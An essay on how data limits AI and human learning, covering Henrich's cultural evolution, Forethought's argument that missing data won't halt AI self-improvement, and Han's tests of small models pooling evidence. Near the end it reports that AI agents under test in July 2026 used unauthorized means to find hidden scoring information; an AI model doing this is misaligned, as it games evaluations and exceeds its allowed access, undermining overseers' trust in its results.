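*Limits to Learning*, an essay on AI and human culture, argues that accumulated data limit what we call intelligence in both people and machines. It draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Children can count because they copy adults, and the Romans kept their clumsy numerals for centuries although they were as clever as we are. Arctic explorers starved in places where the Inuit lived because they didn't know how to build igloos or hunt the local animals. On this view, people find new knowledge by trial and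 error, and most attempts fail. Go was an exception because AI programs could generate almost unlimited data by playing against themselves.

The essay asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or all the research papers of the next fifty years. Many people would sensibly take the papers, which would contain the results of experiments that capable people had chosen. The comparison therefore doesn't separate data from intelligence very well.

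The historical examples show that a lone genius with no inherited knowledge would achieve little, but they are weaker evidence about how many trials new knowledge requires. Nobody planned the trials that led to the igloo or recorded the failures. A culture that learns this way may resemble the engineer who checks one site after another, in which case the time it took is a poor guide to how long a good experimenter would need.

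One reader of the essay objected that some people are far better than others at learning from and reusing what their culture offers. The reply was that even von Neumann, perhaps the best at this, made only incremental advances and never thought to put wheels on his suitcase. It is fair to warn against expecting genius to find everything, but the suitcase example shows that people can overlook useful ideas even when no data are missing.

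The essay presents groups of AI systems as a greater concern than a single system, because a group could build up its own culture. If 1,000 copies of a system each try something different and share the results, every copy can learn from all 1,000 attempts. The essay's argument makes this advantage of software more important.

### AI research inside a data centre

AI research may need few experiments in the outside world, since most of its experiments run on computers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether missing data could stop AI systems from rapidly improving their own software. It distinguishes three things developers might lack: more data like those they already have (quantity), better demonstrations of the same skills (quality), and data on skills their collection leaves out (coverage).

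Forethought, a research organisation, thinks the quantity of data is not a serious obstacle at this stage, because better software gets the same performance from less data. Data quality is a harder problem. Developers can now pay human experts to demonstrate their skills, but once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself. It might do so by thinking for longer, or by setting itself problems that are easier to check than to solve.

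The coverage problem arises when AIs succeed in inventing new AI methods. Today's models understand current methods partly because people have written millions of pages about them. A new method will have no such literature, so the next model may understand it less well. Forethought calls the resources needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax".

It mainly argues that such handicaps would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if missing data made the whole process take more than twice as long.

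The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it doubled with each step, so that the three improvements took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect otherwise, but no measurements. It also accepts that missing data could significantly delay the point when AI can do AI research, and that a shortage of computing power might prevent the acceleration even if missing data did not.

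An AI that had improved itself in this way would still have to learn other jobs. Forethought expects it to learn from examples at least as efficiently as people do. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies may refuse to share such recordings, but Forethought thinks many would agree because of competition and high prices.

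Recordings show how people do their jobs now, but not whether an untested drug works, because nobody knows that yet. Forethought's argument is therefore stronger for AI research and existing jobs than for biology, where recordings don't remove the delays that Amodei and Jones describe.

### Evidence that other people hold

Sometimes the missing evidence exists but nobody has brought it together. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested whether a stronger model or better access to evidence helps more then. In one test, 16 cards each carried a clue about which of 12 answers was right, and no single card was enough to settle it. Several copies of a small language model (8 billion parameters) each read some of the cards. A fixed procedure checked their reports against the cards and combined them in a shared table, which the model used to choose an answer.

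| How Han distributed the cards | Decisive clues in the table | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 readers, 2 cards each | 36% | 26% |
| 3 readers, 4 cards each | 76% | 96% |
| 4 readers, 4 different cards each | 100% | 100% |

With the full table, the small model was 58 percentage points more accurate than a 70-billion-parameter model that made the same number of calls without such a table. In the first row, the table never narrowed the possibilities to one answer, so even a perfect reasoner would often have had to guess.

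The procedure's advantage disappeared in some other tests with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from it in three of them, because the model could work out the same summary from the raw records. Han's puzzles are artificial, and the two models in the card test were much weaker than the best available in 2026. Still, the results show that a better model can replace a procedure that only organises evidence the model already has, but can't infer a clue it never receives.

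Outside such a test, a capable agent may ask for another card or look for one. In July 2026, AI agents being tested used unauthorized means to look for hidden information about how they were scored.

Reports from other people can also be false. In a computer simulation in which some reporters had a reason to lie, Han found that inspecting a tenth of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%. Having better-informed reporters but no inspections raised accuracy by less. When the inspectors could not recognise a false report, even the heaviest penalties made no difference.
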